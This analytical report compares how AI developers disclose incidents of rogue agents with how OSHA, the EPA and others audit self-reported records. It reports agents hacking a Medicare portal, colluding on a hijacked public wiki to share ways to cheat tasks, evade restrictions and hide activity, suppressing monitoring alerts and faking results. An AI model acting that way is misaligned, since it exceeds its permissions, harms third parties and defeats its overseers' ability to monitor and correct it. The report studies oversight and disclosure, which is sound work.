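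In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get into one health agency's private data, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents released to the Australian parliament.

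OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, it would have expired by August 27. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

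OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, but the agency didn't need a full account to start repairs. It confirmed on September 15 that the weakness was real, so anyone else could have exploited it during the weeks OpenAI spent preparing its message. The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

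The German incident became public without OpenAI's help. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that, starting in May, agents took over DseWiki, a publicly editable site for programmers. They used it as a message board to swap advice on cheating at tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 of their edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. About half of the agents signed with names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

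Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false and said it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. Anonymous accounts are hard to weigh against a denial. The server logs are better evidence on one point, because they showed the researchers that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

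OpenAI had meanwhile let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A company that discloses voluntarily can choose what outsiders may examine, and the German incident began before the period OpenAI chose.

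### What OpenAI published and what it told investigators

After the German story broke, OpenAI admitted that its incident reporting needed to improve (Euronews, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026). Eight days later, on September 16, it published six cases in which models had tried to hide mistakes, made up data or acted without permission, and promised to disclose such behaviour more systematically (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest four as "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

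California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

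If those 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew of. Both numbers are rarely available for the same company, but they don't measure how complete its reporting was, because no law is known to have required OpenAI to report all 80. The figures also come from the plaintiff's side. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. But the 80 includes only the incidents that OpenAI had noticed.

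Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had been transparent and that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

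The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled the public about its safeguards. It relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and doesn't accuse OpenAI of failing to file a report under SB 53. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. But a court could count many more violations, for example one for each misled customer. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, and those demands matter much more to the company than a fine per incident.

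### Does the lawsuit discourage disclosure?

Other developers may conclude that OpenAI disclosed too much. Boone reports that Bonta's case cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as research it published a month later on how hard capable models are to supervise. A lawyer at another company could reasonably advise against publishing anything similar.

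But silence would not have protected OpenAI from the main allegation. Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything. Investigators might well have traced the agents to OpenAI, which would then have faced a similar lawsuit with an added accusation of concealment. The German incident came out through two researchers who found it without inside access to the company.

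Nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed the Medicare breach in the 83 days before OpenAI's email. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into also seem not to have noticed. An agent that leaves 15,000 edits on a public website is much easier to catch than one that only reads a few files. The known cases also make discovery look more certain than it is, because they can't include incidents that companies successfully hid.

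The risk of a lawsuit probably discourages disclosure most when only the developer knows about an incident, which is also when a reporting law is most useful. A legislature can estimate how much larger the fine for concealment must be to offset this. For each extra dollar that an incident costs the developer once it is public, the fine must rise by a dollar if the chance of discovery is 50%, and by nine dollars if it is 10%. Making developers pay for the harm their models do may be right for other reasons, but it gives them more reason to hide incidents unless the fine rises enough to offset it.

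Confidentiality can make reporting cheaper than silence. Suppose a confidential report to the state costs the developer in the first example $500,000, mostly from answering difficult questions, while public exposure would still cost $5 million plus the $1 million fine. At a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs $600,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper even without a larger fine. This supports keeping incident reports out of public records, as all three state laws do. However, it works only if developers trust the state not to leak a report or use it against them, and it means the public cannot check the reports.

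A larger fine for hiding known incidents could give a company that wants to avoid reporting a stronger reason to end an investigation early, because the fine applies only to what the company knows.

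## Audits of reported records: what they found and whether they helped

An audit is an outside check of a reporter's records against other evidence. It can measure errors in the records, correct the records it examines, and make other reporters more careful because they might be audited next. These effects differ greatly in size. Suppose 100,000 workplaces each have ten injuries a year and log eight of them, leaving 200,000 injuries unrecorded. Inspectors who audit 250 workplaces at random will get a decent estimate of the missing share. If they also correct every log they see, they add 500 injuries, or 0.25% of those missing. But if the prospect of an audit leads every other workplace to log one more injury, that adds almost 100,000. An audit programme can therefore measure underreporting well but barely improve an inventory's completeness if it doesn't make other reporters more careful.

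### How OSHA audited injury logs

From the mid-1990s OSHA collected injury figures each year from about 80,000 workplaces, mostly in dangerous industries, and used them to decide where to send inspectors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran a separate survey and, GAO notes, did not verify the data. OSHA checked its figures by auditing the logs of about 250 workplaces a year.

OSHA (2009) describes the audits of 2006 records, the programme's eleventh round. The agency sorted a list of 117,306 workplaces with at least 40 employees by industry, region and size, and drew 399 at regular intervals. It then dropped 139, either because their state did not take part in the audits or because the workplace had not sent in usable figures. The second exclusion removed nonreporters before the audits began. Inspectors ran out of resources for some of the remaining 260, and OSHA ended up with 241 usable audits.

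At each workplace, software picked a random sample of employees. The inspector went through the employer's records on them, such as compensation claims, medical files, accident reports and absences, and worked out which injuries belonged in the log. The inspector then checked those injuries against the log, and the log against the figures the employer had sent to OSHA.

OSHA concluded that 98% of workplaces recorded their injuries accurately, and that 96% accurately recorded the more serious cases, in which the worker missed days, had restricted duties or moved to another job. Differences between the logs and the figures sent to OSHA would have changed the inspection priority of only one workplace.

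### What a 98% pass rate means

The 98% is the share of workplaces that passed a test, not the share of injuries that were logged. OSHA set the passing mark at 95% accuracy and used a statistical test to judge whether each workplace reached it. Inspectors found an average of only 2.4 reportable cases per workplace, too few to tell a careful employer from a sloppy one. If an employer logs 80% of its injuries and the inspector looks at three of them, there is a 51% chance that all three are in the log. Even a workplace with a missing injury could pass. Only four workplaces failed, although inspectors found 32 unlogged cases. The five workplaces that OSHA singles out accounted for only 11 of those cases, so the other 21 must have been at other workplaces.

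The individual cases are more informative. This table combines the different errors that OSHA lists.

| | All reportable cases | More serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Found by inspectors | 577 | 419 |
| Missing from the log | 32 | 22 |
| Logged as less serious than they were | – | 28 |
| Wrongly included | 76 | 18 |
| Total according to the logs | 621 | 387 |

The logs contained about 8% too many cases overall and about 8% too few serious ones. An auditor who compared only the totals would have concluded that employers slightly overreported. OSHA warns against drawing broad conclusions from these raw counts, since it designed its sample to classify workplaces. But the Washington research on employers' logs suggested the same pattern.

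These audits may conflict less than they seem to with the studies that matched the injury survey to compensation claims, although the audits' results look much more favourable. Inspectors found 206 cases with days away from work. Employers had left 13 of them off the log and put another 8 in a less serious category, so 10% were missing or misclassified. In Washington State, about 30% of eligible claims were missing from the survey, and employers' log errors explained 78 of the 171 missing claims that researchers asked about. If that proportion held for all the missing claims, log errors would have kept about 14% of eligible claims out of the survey. Both estimates are rough, and the audits covered only larger workplaces, which tend to report better. Much of the remaining gap comes from steps the audits did not examine, such as filling out the Bureau's survey.

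### What the inspectors could not see

GAO reviewed the programme in 2009 and concluded that it might not be adequate. The main weakness was that almost all the evidence came from the employer. An inspector reading the employer's records would not find an injury that a worker never mentioned or that a supervisor kept out of every file.

Interviewing workers could have helped, but OSHA let inspectors decide whether to do it. Inspectors interviewed workers in about half of the 753 audits of records from 2003 to 2005. In 72% of the audits with interviews, they spoke to fewer people than the procedures recommended, so only about one in seven of all the audits included the recommended number of interviews.

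The interviews also came too late. After the year in which the injuries happened, OSHA took a year to collect the data and up to nine more months to do the audits. It might not interview a worker hurt in January 2007 until the autumn of 2009, when the worker might have left or forgotten the injury. Inspectors told GAO that they rarely learned about unrecorded injuries from the interviews. OSHA's analysts later suggested also asking about the most recent year, which would be an easy improvement.

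Finally, the audits left out eight industries with high injury rates, among them amusement parks, ski facilities and industrial laundries. OSHA had not updated its list of dangerous industries since 2002. One of its regulations required the agency to use an old system of industry codes, and officials said changing the regulation was not a priority. OSHA could not pick an employer in these industries for an audit, and was also unlikely to pick one for an inspection based on its injury rate.

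GAO recommended fixing all of this, and OSHA agreed. The fixes would have made the audits better at measuring errors, but we can't tell from GAO's criticisms how many injuries the inspectors had missed. Someone would have to audit the same workplaces again with better evidence, such as prompt interviews or insurers' files, to find out.

### Whether the audits improved reporting

The share of workplaces that passed rose from about 90% in the first four years to about 95% in the next two, and to 98% in the audits of 2006 records. There are better explanations for this rise than the audits.

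Few employers had reason to fear an audit. With 241 audits among 117,306 workplaces, each workplace could expect one about every 490 years. Inspectors also check logs during ordinary safety inspections, which raises the chance of a check, but they would have done so without the audit programme.

In the early years, OSHA also changed how it chose workplaces, so the earliest pass rates come from a somewhat different group. In 2002 it introduced new recordkeeping rules intended to be simpler. The pass rate in the first year under those rules was about the same as before, so the rules probably explain little of the early rise, though employers may have needed time to adjust.

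OSHA could have tested the effect of its audits cheaply. Because it picked workplaces by a mechanical rule, it could have compared later changes in logged injuries at audited workplaces with those at similar unaudited ones. A rise only at the audited workplaces would suggest that audits improve later reporting, while a rise in both groups would point to some other cause, such as a busier economy. OSHA's analysis compares each year's sample with earlier samples, which cannot separate the effect of audits from other causes. The programme therefore provides useful evidence about errors in employers' logs, but almost none about whether audits reduce them.

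### When inspectors choose suspicious workplaces

By 2009 OSHA was also running an enforcement programme that looked for employers in dangerous industries whose injury rates were suspiciously low. Its inspectors followed procedures very similar to those of the audits, according to OSHA, but the results can't be interpreted the same way.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workplaces, 100 leave injuries out of their logs. Inspectors visit 80 workplaces whose rates look too low and find missing injuries at 40 of them. Half of the inspected workplaces had incomplete logs, but only 10% of all workplaces did, so applying the inspection result to the whole group would greatly overstate how common the problem is. The inspectors also missed 60 of the 100 workplaces with incomplete logs, perhaps because those employers reported enough injuries to look normal.

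Targeting is still a sensible way to correct records. A random choice of 80 workplaces would have turned up about eight with missing injuries instead of 40. Targeting may also deter underreporting more, since employers who report an implausibly low rate have reason to expect a visit. But they can respond by hiding just few enough injuries to avoid attention. An agency that wants to know how complete its inventory is needs some random audits alongside the targeted ones.

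### Why the toxics inventory had so few reviews

The EPA had done even less than OSHA to check the early toxics inventory, though the difference was not huge. By 1991 it had reviewed data from 27 facilities, about one in 700 of those that reported, while OSHA audited one workplace in 490 every year. The bigger problem is that nothing indicates the EPA chose its 27 at random. If it had done so and found serious errors at nine, it could have estimated that somewhere between a sixth and a half of all facilities had such errors, a wide range but more informative than no estimate.

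EPA officials told Peach that they planned to pay more attention to data quality but did not expect to do many more reviews. They preferred to use their few inspectors to look for nonreporters. Peach thought this understandable, and it probably was the faster way to make the inventory more complete. At least 10,000 facilities were missing, and finding one can add a whole plant's emissions, while checking a plant that has already filed may move one figure slightly up or down. But with so few reviews, readers of the inventory had little idea how far to trust the reported figures.

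The EPA later visited some plants to check whether they had applied the reporting thresholds and calculated their releases correctly. It used the results of these surveys in its *TRI Data Quality Reports*, which cover the data for 1994 to 1996. Plants took part voluntarily, and the EPA kept the findings confidential. Confidentiality probably made managers more candid, but a plant that knows its figures are bad is less likely to volunteer, so the surveys may understate the errors. Because outsiders couldn't learn which plants had made mistakes, the surveys also gave other plants little reason to worry about their own figures. At most, they could help the EPA write clearer instructions.

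### What outsiders could examine at OpenAI

AI developers face no equivalent of OSHA's audits. California's SB 53 does not require them to bring in outside auditors, though the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly audits, as Mission Local reports. So far, outsiders have examined only what companies have allowed them to examine.

The most detailed example is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach by two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists further limits besides the 18-day window and the agreement not to judge OpenAI's response. Almost all the transcripts the researchers read dated from the window's final week. The investigation excluded what the agents had done earlier, during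 training, and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to Mission Local, the researchers also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own published report on the breach.

Within those limits, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's test was scored. The accepted explanation had been that they were after the answers.

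OpenAI supplied the evidence, so the researchers had to check whether it was complete. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that only talked about the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They then took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had pieces missing, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity.

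This is a second-source check, much like matching an injury log to compensation claims, and it is better evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed everything over. The usual weakness applies, since both lists came from the same company. The check also measures only how much of one known incident the researchers could see, not how many other incidents OpenAI had.

Interviews again proved useful. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff, and several people told them that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. That was outside the agreed window, and METR mentions it only in a footnote, but the footnote appeared before Reuters reported that agents had been using a German website in this way. An auditor free to follow up the remark might have found that incident first.

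The transcripts were also so long that the researchers left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. Injury auditors, by contrast, don't have to rely on the employer to read the files for them. The model produced over 1,000 pages and made mistakes, at one point overlooking a large amount of data for some time before anyone noticed. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out.

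METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free model use that it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR states that, apart from the removals it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR also says its researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, a worry that an inspector with a legal right to enter would not have. This influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

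### A fourth incident at Anthropic

The clearest sign that outside scrutiny can make an AI developer's reports more complete comes from Anthropic. The company had already disclosed three incidents from its July search of 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the outside auditor, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

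Anthropic then ran a much wider automated search of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The first search found three of the four incidents now known. It missed the fourth because that incident was not in the 141,000 transcripts it covered, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. The larger search may have missed incidents for the same reason. The model that submitted real visa applications during a test is not among the four cases, so either the search didn't include that test, the search failed to flag it, or it was classed as less serious.

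One episode cannot prove that audits work. Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts anyway, and it was already looking for incidents before METR became involved. Still, having to hand over records forces a company to work out which records it has, and that alone can uncover gaps. Employers probably also correct their injury logs when an inspector schedules a visit, which improves those logs but makes the audit a worse guide to the accuracy of unaudited ones.

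### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. These reports are not lists of incidents, but reviewers who see the unpublished version can check whether the public one gives a fair picture.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The report's internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

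Readers of the public report could not have found this out, since every sentence in it might be accurate. The review was limited, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. They could find what Anthropic had left out of the public version but not what it had left out of both. Anthropic could have removed passages from the review or blocked its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

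Outside reviewers had better terms by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR was free to disclose any removals and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different dangers, so this more critical finding can't simply be attributed to better access.

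Reviews may also lead to corrections. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, and in the second it anticipated certain changes to the report's public text. If Anthropic made those changes because of METR's comments, the review improved the report, whereas OSHA's audits are not known to have improved many of the logs they examined.

### Whether a company can send its auditor away

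In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents and verify that the company follows its safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client's employees might have to decline the audit.

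The criticism about ties is fair, but METR's published work doesn't read like that of a captured auditor. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate and that a warning threshold might already have been crossed. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor after a bad report, but a developer can end a voluntary arrangement or, less visibly, offer a narrower scope next time. Outsiders might not know what the auditor had asked to see.

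Audits could cover AI more fully than workplace safety, because millions of workplaces have injuries but only a small number of companies train models above the threshold in the state laws. An auditor could visit every one of these companies every year. Developers would then have to assume that an auditor will check their records, which almost no employer on OSHA's list had reason to expect. The audits could therefore influence what companies report between visits, provided the auditor can choose which records to open.

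The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Its proposal would avoid many of the restrictions that METR accepted at OpenAI. But an investigation that starts with a known incident can't find incidents the company never noticed, so the auditor would also need to examine records in which nobody suspects a problem.

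## Random checks, second sources and direct measurement

A regulator can find unreported events by checking reporters at random, comparing their reports with a second source, or measuring the events directly. All three methods have worked outside AI, but less well when the reporter can influence what the regulator sees.

### Why predictable checks fail

The US Clean Air Act limits the amount of fine dust in outdoor air. State and local agencies run the monitors and send the readings to the EPA. For decades, many monitors ran only every sixth day because a technician had to collect a filter after each sample. According to EPA figures from 1993, this schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA published a calendar of the monitored days before each year began.

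Suppose a county needs its average reading to fall by 6%. It can cut pollution by 6% all year, or only on the 61 days when the monitors run. Both give the same reading, but the second takes a sixth of the effort.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to check air quality on days when monitors were off. Near 1,193 sites that sampled every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near monitors that mostly used the same six-day schedule but tracked pollutants without a legal limit. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and barely changed on the others.

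A gap of 1.6% makes a monitor understate the year's average by only about 1.3%. But the gap grew to more than 7% after months in which a county's readings had exceeded the annual limit. If a 7% gap lasted all year, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would record 14.6 and appear to meet the limit of 15 that applied at the time.

This test applies to whole counties rather than factories, and some local governments seem to have helped their counties pass. When they expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to do so on monitored days. This affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it probably explains little of the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can move production to another day.

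The EPA's Office of Inspector General warned in *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) that the published monitoring calendar let companies time their emissions to avoid the monitors. Its analysis of 2014 to 2020 found that when monitors were off, fine dust was about 9% higher near those on a three-day schedule and 4% higher near daily ones. The office identified 31 sites that officially met the current limit but would exceed it once this difference was counted.

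These results don't fully agree with those of Zou, who found a gap at six-day sites but no clear gap at three-day or daily sites. The watchdog's results for six-day sites were inconclusive. The two analyses cover different years and use different measurements. The watchdog's pollution estimates combined satellite data with readings from monitoring sites, so the lack of a reading on days when a monitor is off may itself affect the estimates. The EPA's air office said that its own analyses did not support the watchdog's findings, but it did not share those analyses. Zou's evidence is stronger because it uses less-processed satellite data and includes several comparisons in which no gap should appear.

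Daily monitors also go offline, for example for maintenance, and the agency that runs them can often choose when. It has a reason to choose polluted days, because high readings bring costly pollution controls to its area. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. The EPA is unlikely to notice such a pattern through manual checks. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency examined about 20 data points, while the agency would submit an estimated 446,000 for fine dust alone in the three years such an audit covers.

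The EPA stopped posting the monitoring calendar in December 2024. This may help less than it seems to, because anyone who knows one monitored day on a regular schedule can find the rest by counting forward three or six days at a time. If the days were random and secret, a county could lower its expected reading only by lowering pollution on every day. More frequent monitoring doesn't solve the problem if the polluter can watch the results. Texas gave one company a monitor's readings every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less.

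### Random inspections in Norway

Random selection also lets a regulator measure how much self-reports leave out, because the firms that inspectors visit should be no better or worse than the rest. Norway's environmental agency did this with about 2,000 importers of goods that might contain hazardous substances, such as toys, electronics and construction products. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed 534 checks up to 2010. In 114 of them, chosen at random, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its compliance. In the other 420, the firm filled in the form itself and mailed it back.

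Officials found violations at 54% of firms during the visits, compared with 30% in the self-reports. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 to 34 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures imply that self-reports revealed violations at 44% fewer firms, although Telle writes "80 percent fewer". Some firms may have concealed violations, while others may not have known the rules well enough to recognise them. Officials can also overlook violations, so 54% may be too low.

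The experiment also tested whether a check improves later behaviour, which OSHA's audits of injury logs could not do. The Norwegian agency found violations at 26% of firms it had checked the year before and at 41% of firms it had not. The difference was larger after a visit (28 percentage points) than after a self-report (12 percentage points).

This is encouraging, but almost 80% of all the checks were self-reports, so much of the evidence that firms had improved came from the firms. A firm that has completed the form once may have fixed its violations, or may have learned which answers avoid trouble. Telle got a similar result after accounting for the type of check, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing only the firms that officials visited in the second year would be a better test.

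A letter announcing more frequent checks had no measurable benefit. The agency found violations at 41% of firms that received it and 33% of firms that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telle suggests that firms expected only a warning for a first offence, so they had little reason to comply until they were caught. If that is right, random checks can improve the behaviour of firms not yet checked only if a first offence carries a penalty.

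Random checks are also not always a good way to find the worst offenders. In an experiment for *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a state regulator in India to increase inspections at a random set of factories. These factories were more than twice as likely as others to be cited for violating pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the standard. Inspectors who choose their own targets may already know which factories are extreme polluters.

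### How the census of deaths at work confirms each case

To count deaths at work, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and its state partners supplement information from employers with death certificates, compensation records, coroners' reports, OSHA reports, traffic records and the news. They normally need two independent documents, or one document and a follow-up questionnaire, to count a death, according to the Bureau's *Data from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*.

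Searching many sources helps find deaths, while requiring a second document keeps out deaths that had nothing to do with work. These two aims conflict. Suppose two independent sources each record 80% of deaths at work. Together they include 96%, but only 64% appear in both. A census that accepted only deaths in both sources would be less complete than either source alone.

Follow-up questionnaires reduce this problem. About 15% of deaths need one, either to confirm the link to work or to fill in missing details, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Staff also use judgement when they cannot independently confirm that a death was work-related. For 2024, they reviewed over 25,500 documents and counted 34 unconfirmed deaths because the first document made a link to work likely, according to the Bureau's *Technical notes*.

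The census leaves out most deaths from occupational illness. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods*, a complete count is not feasible because these illnesses can take a long time to develop and often have several causes. If a retired builder dies of cancer 30 years after breathing in asbestos, the death certificate may mention neither the asbestos nor the employer. Collecting more documents doesn't help if none of them connects the death to the job.

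### Press searches and deaths during arrests

Second sources matter more when whoever files the report might face blame. In 2003 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics began trying to count everyone who died while police were arresting them, relying mainly on reports from law enforcement. The bureau's *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2015) estimates that the programme captured about 49% of killings by police from 2003 to 2009 and in 2011. A separate FBI record captured 46%, and 28% of the killings were in neither.

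In 2010 the programme began to rely more on news stories and other public information. It recorded 496 killings by police in 2009 and 689 in 2011 (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2015). Its estimated coverage reached 69% in 2011, so better counting probably explains most of the rise.

The programme stopped collecting data in 2014 and tried a new method the following year. Banks, Ruddle and colleagues describe it in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16*. Software sorted more than 2 million news articles and passed on about 250,000 for people to read. About 8% of these pointed to a possible arrest-related death. Of the deaths identified in the first ten months, 18% appeared in only one article, so a narrower search would have missed many of them.

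Staff then asked police forces, medical examiners and coroners to confirm these deaths and add any others. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2019) gives the resulting total for June to August 2015 as 424 deaths. The press search had found 376 of them (89%), and the agencies added the other 48. The table leaves out 25 deaths whose manner was undetermined or unknown.

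| Manner of death | Deaths | Share found by the press search |
|---|---|---|
| Killing by police, justified or not | 268 | 99.6% |
| Suicide | 75 | 83% |
| Accident | 50 | 54% |
| Natural causes | 6 | 17% |

Coverage of killings by police therefore appears to have risen from about half to almost all of them, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The older one is a share of an estimated total, while the 99.6% is a share of known killings, which leaves out any killing that neither the press nor an agency mentioned. Staff also surveyed only some of the agencies where the press search had found nothing, and probably missed a few deaths at the others.

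The agencies alone would have produced a worse count. No agency confirmed 53 of the 376 deaths that the press search found, because the agencies either denied them or did not reply. Some agencies denied a suicide because they did not think it belonged in the count. But the press search missed almost half of the accidents, which the agencies added.

A later federal count had many of the same gaps. A 2014 law required states to report deaths in custody, including deaths during arrests, and the Justice Department assigned a different office to collect the reports. Both offices were collecting reports of prison and jail deaths in the last three months of 2019. The original office received reports of 1,264 deaths and the new one 744, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Death in Custody Reporting Act*.

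Congress's auditors then compared the states' reports for fiscal year 2021 with public data and found nearly 1,000 deaths that the states may not have reported (GAO, *Deaths in Custody*). VOA (2022) reports that 649 of these were arrest-related deaths in a public database and 341 were prison deaths that the states had disclosed on their own websites. A state that has already published a death online has little reason to hide it from the Justice Department, so carelessness or confusion better explains those 341.

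Finding a missing death also doesn't guarantee a useful record of it. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation, reviewed about 1,000 randomly selected entries in the federal data. More than three quarters did not meet the government's minimum criteria for describing a death.

### Benzene monitors at oil refineries

Regulators can often measure pollution directly. About a decade ago, the EPA required oil refineries to install benzene monitors around their boundaries and to cut emissions when readings passed a set level. At one refinery in New Mexico, the average benzene level for the year was more than 100 times what the EPA had calculated from the refinery's earlier reports, according to Song. Benzene levels near refineries soon began to fall steeply. The New Mexico refinery's level dropped sharply within four years and met the EPA's standard by 2022.

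The rule combined measurement with a duty to act, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. It is also hard to rule out other causes without comparing these refineries with similar plants that had no monitors. But a fall in measured benzene is much better evidence of cleaner air than a fall in reported emissions, because a plant can't lower the reading by choosing a more convenient estimate. The refineries install the monitors themselves, so someone still has to check that the equipment works and is in the right place.

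A benzene monitor also measures only benzene. Song notes that other pollutants often leak alongside it, so fixing a benzene leak can reduce them too. A chemical that escapes from a different part of the plant could still go unmeasured.

After the monitoring test at 20 other plants, the EPA adopted rules in 2024 that would have required permanent monitors at more than 130 industrial plants. It estimated that monitoring would cost coke plants about $107,000 a year. Repairing the leaks the monitors found would probably cost far more, which helps explain why the industry objected. In 2025 the Trump administration paused the effort and exempted about 50 chemical plants for two years.

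### Cheap air sensors and reported emissions

Neighbours can also measure the air themselves. PurpleAir sensors cost between $140 and $300, measure fine particles and upload the results to a public map. *Citizen Monitoring and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Nguyen 2025, working draft) compared plants that had a sensor within five miles with plants that had none within ten. Over the three years after a sensor appeared, the leaks that nearby plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory fell by about 6.4% relative to the others, or about 365 pounds a year for the average plant.

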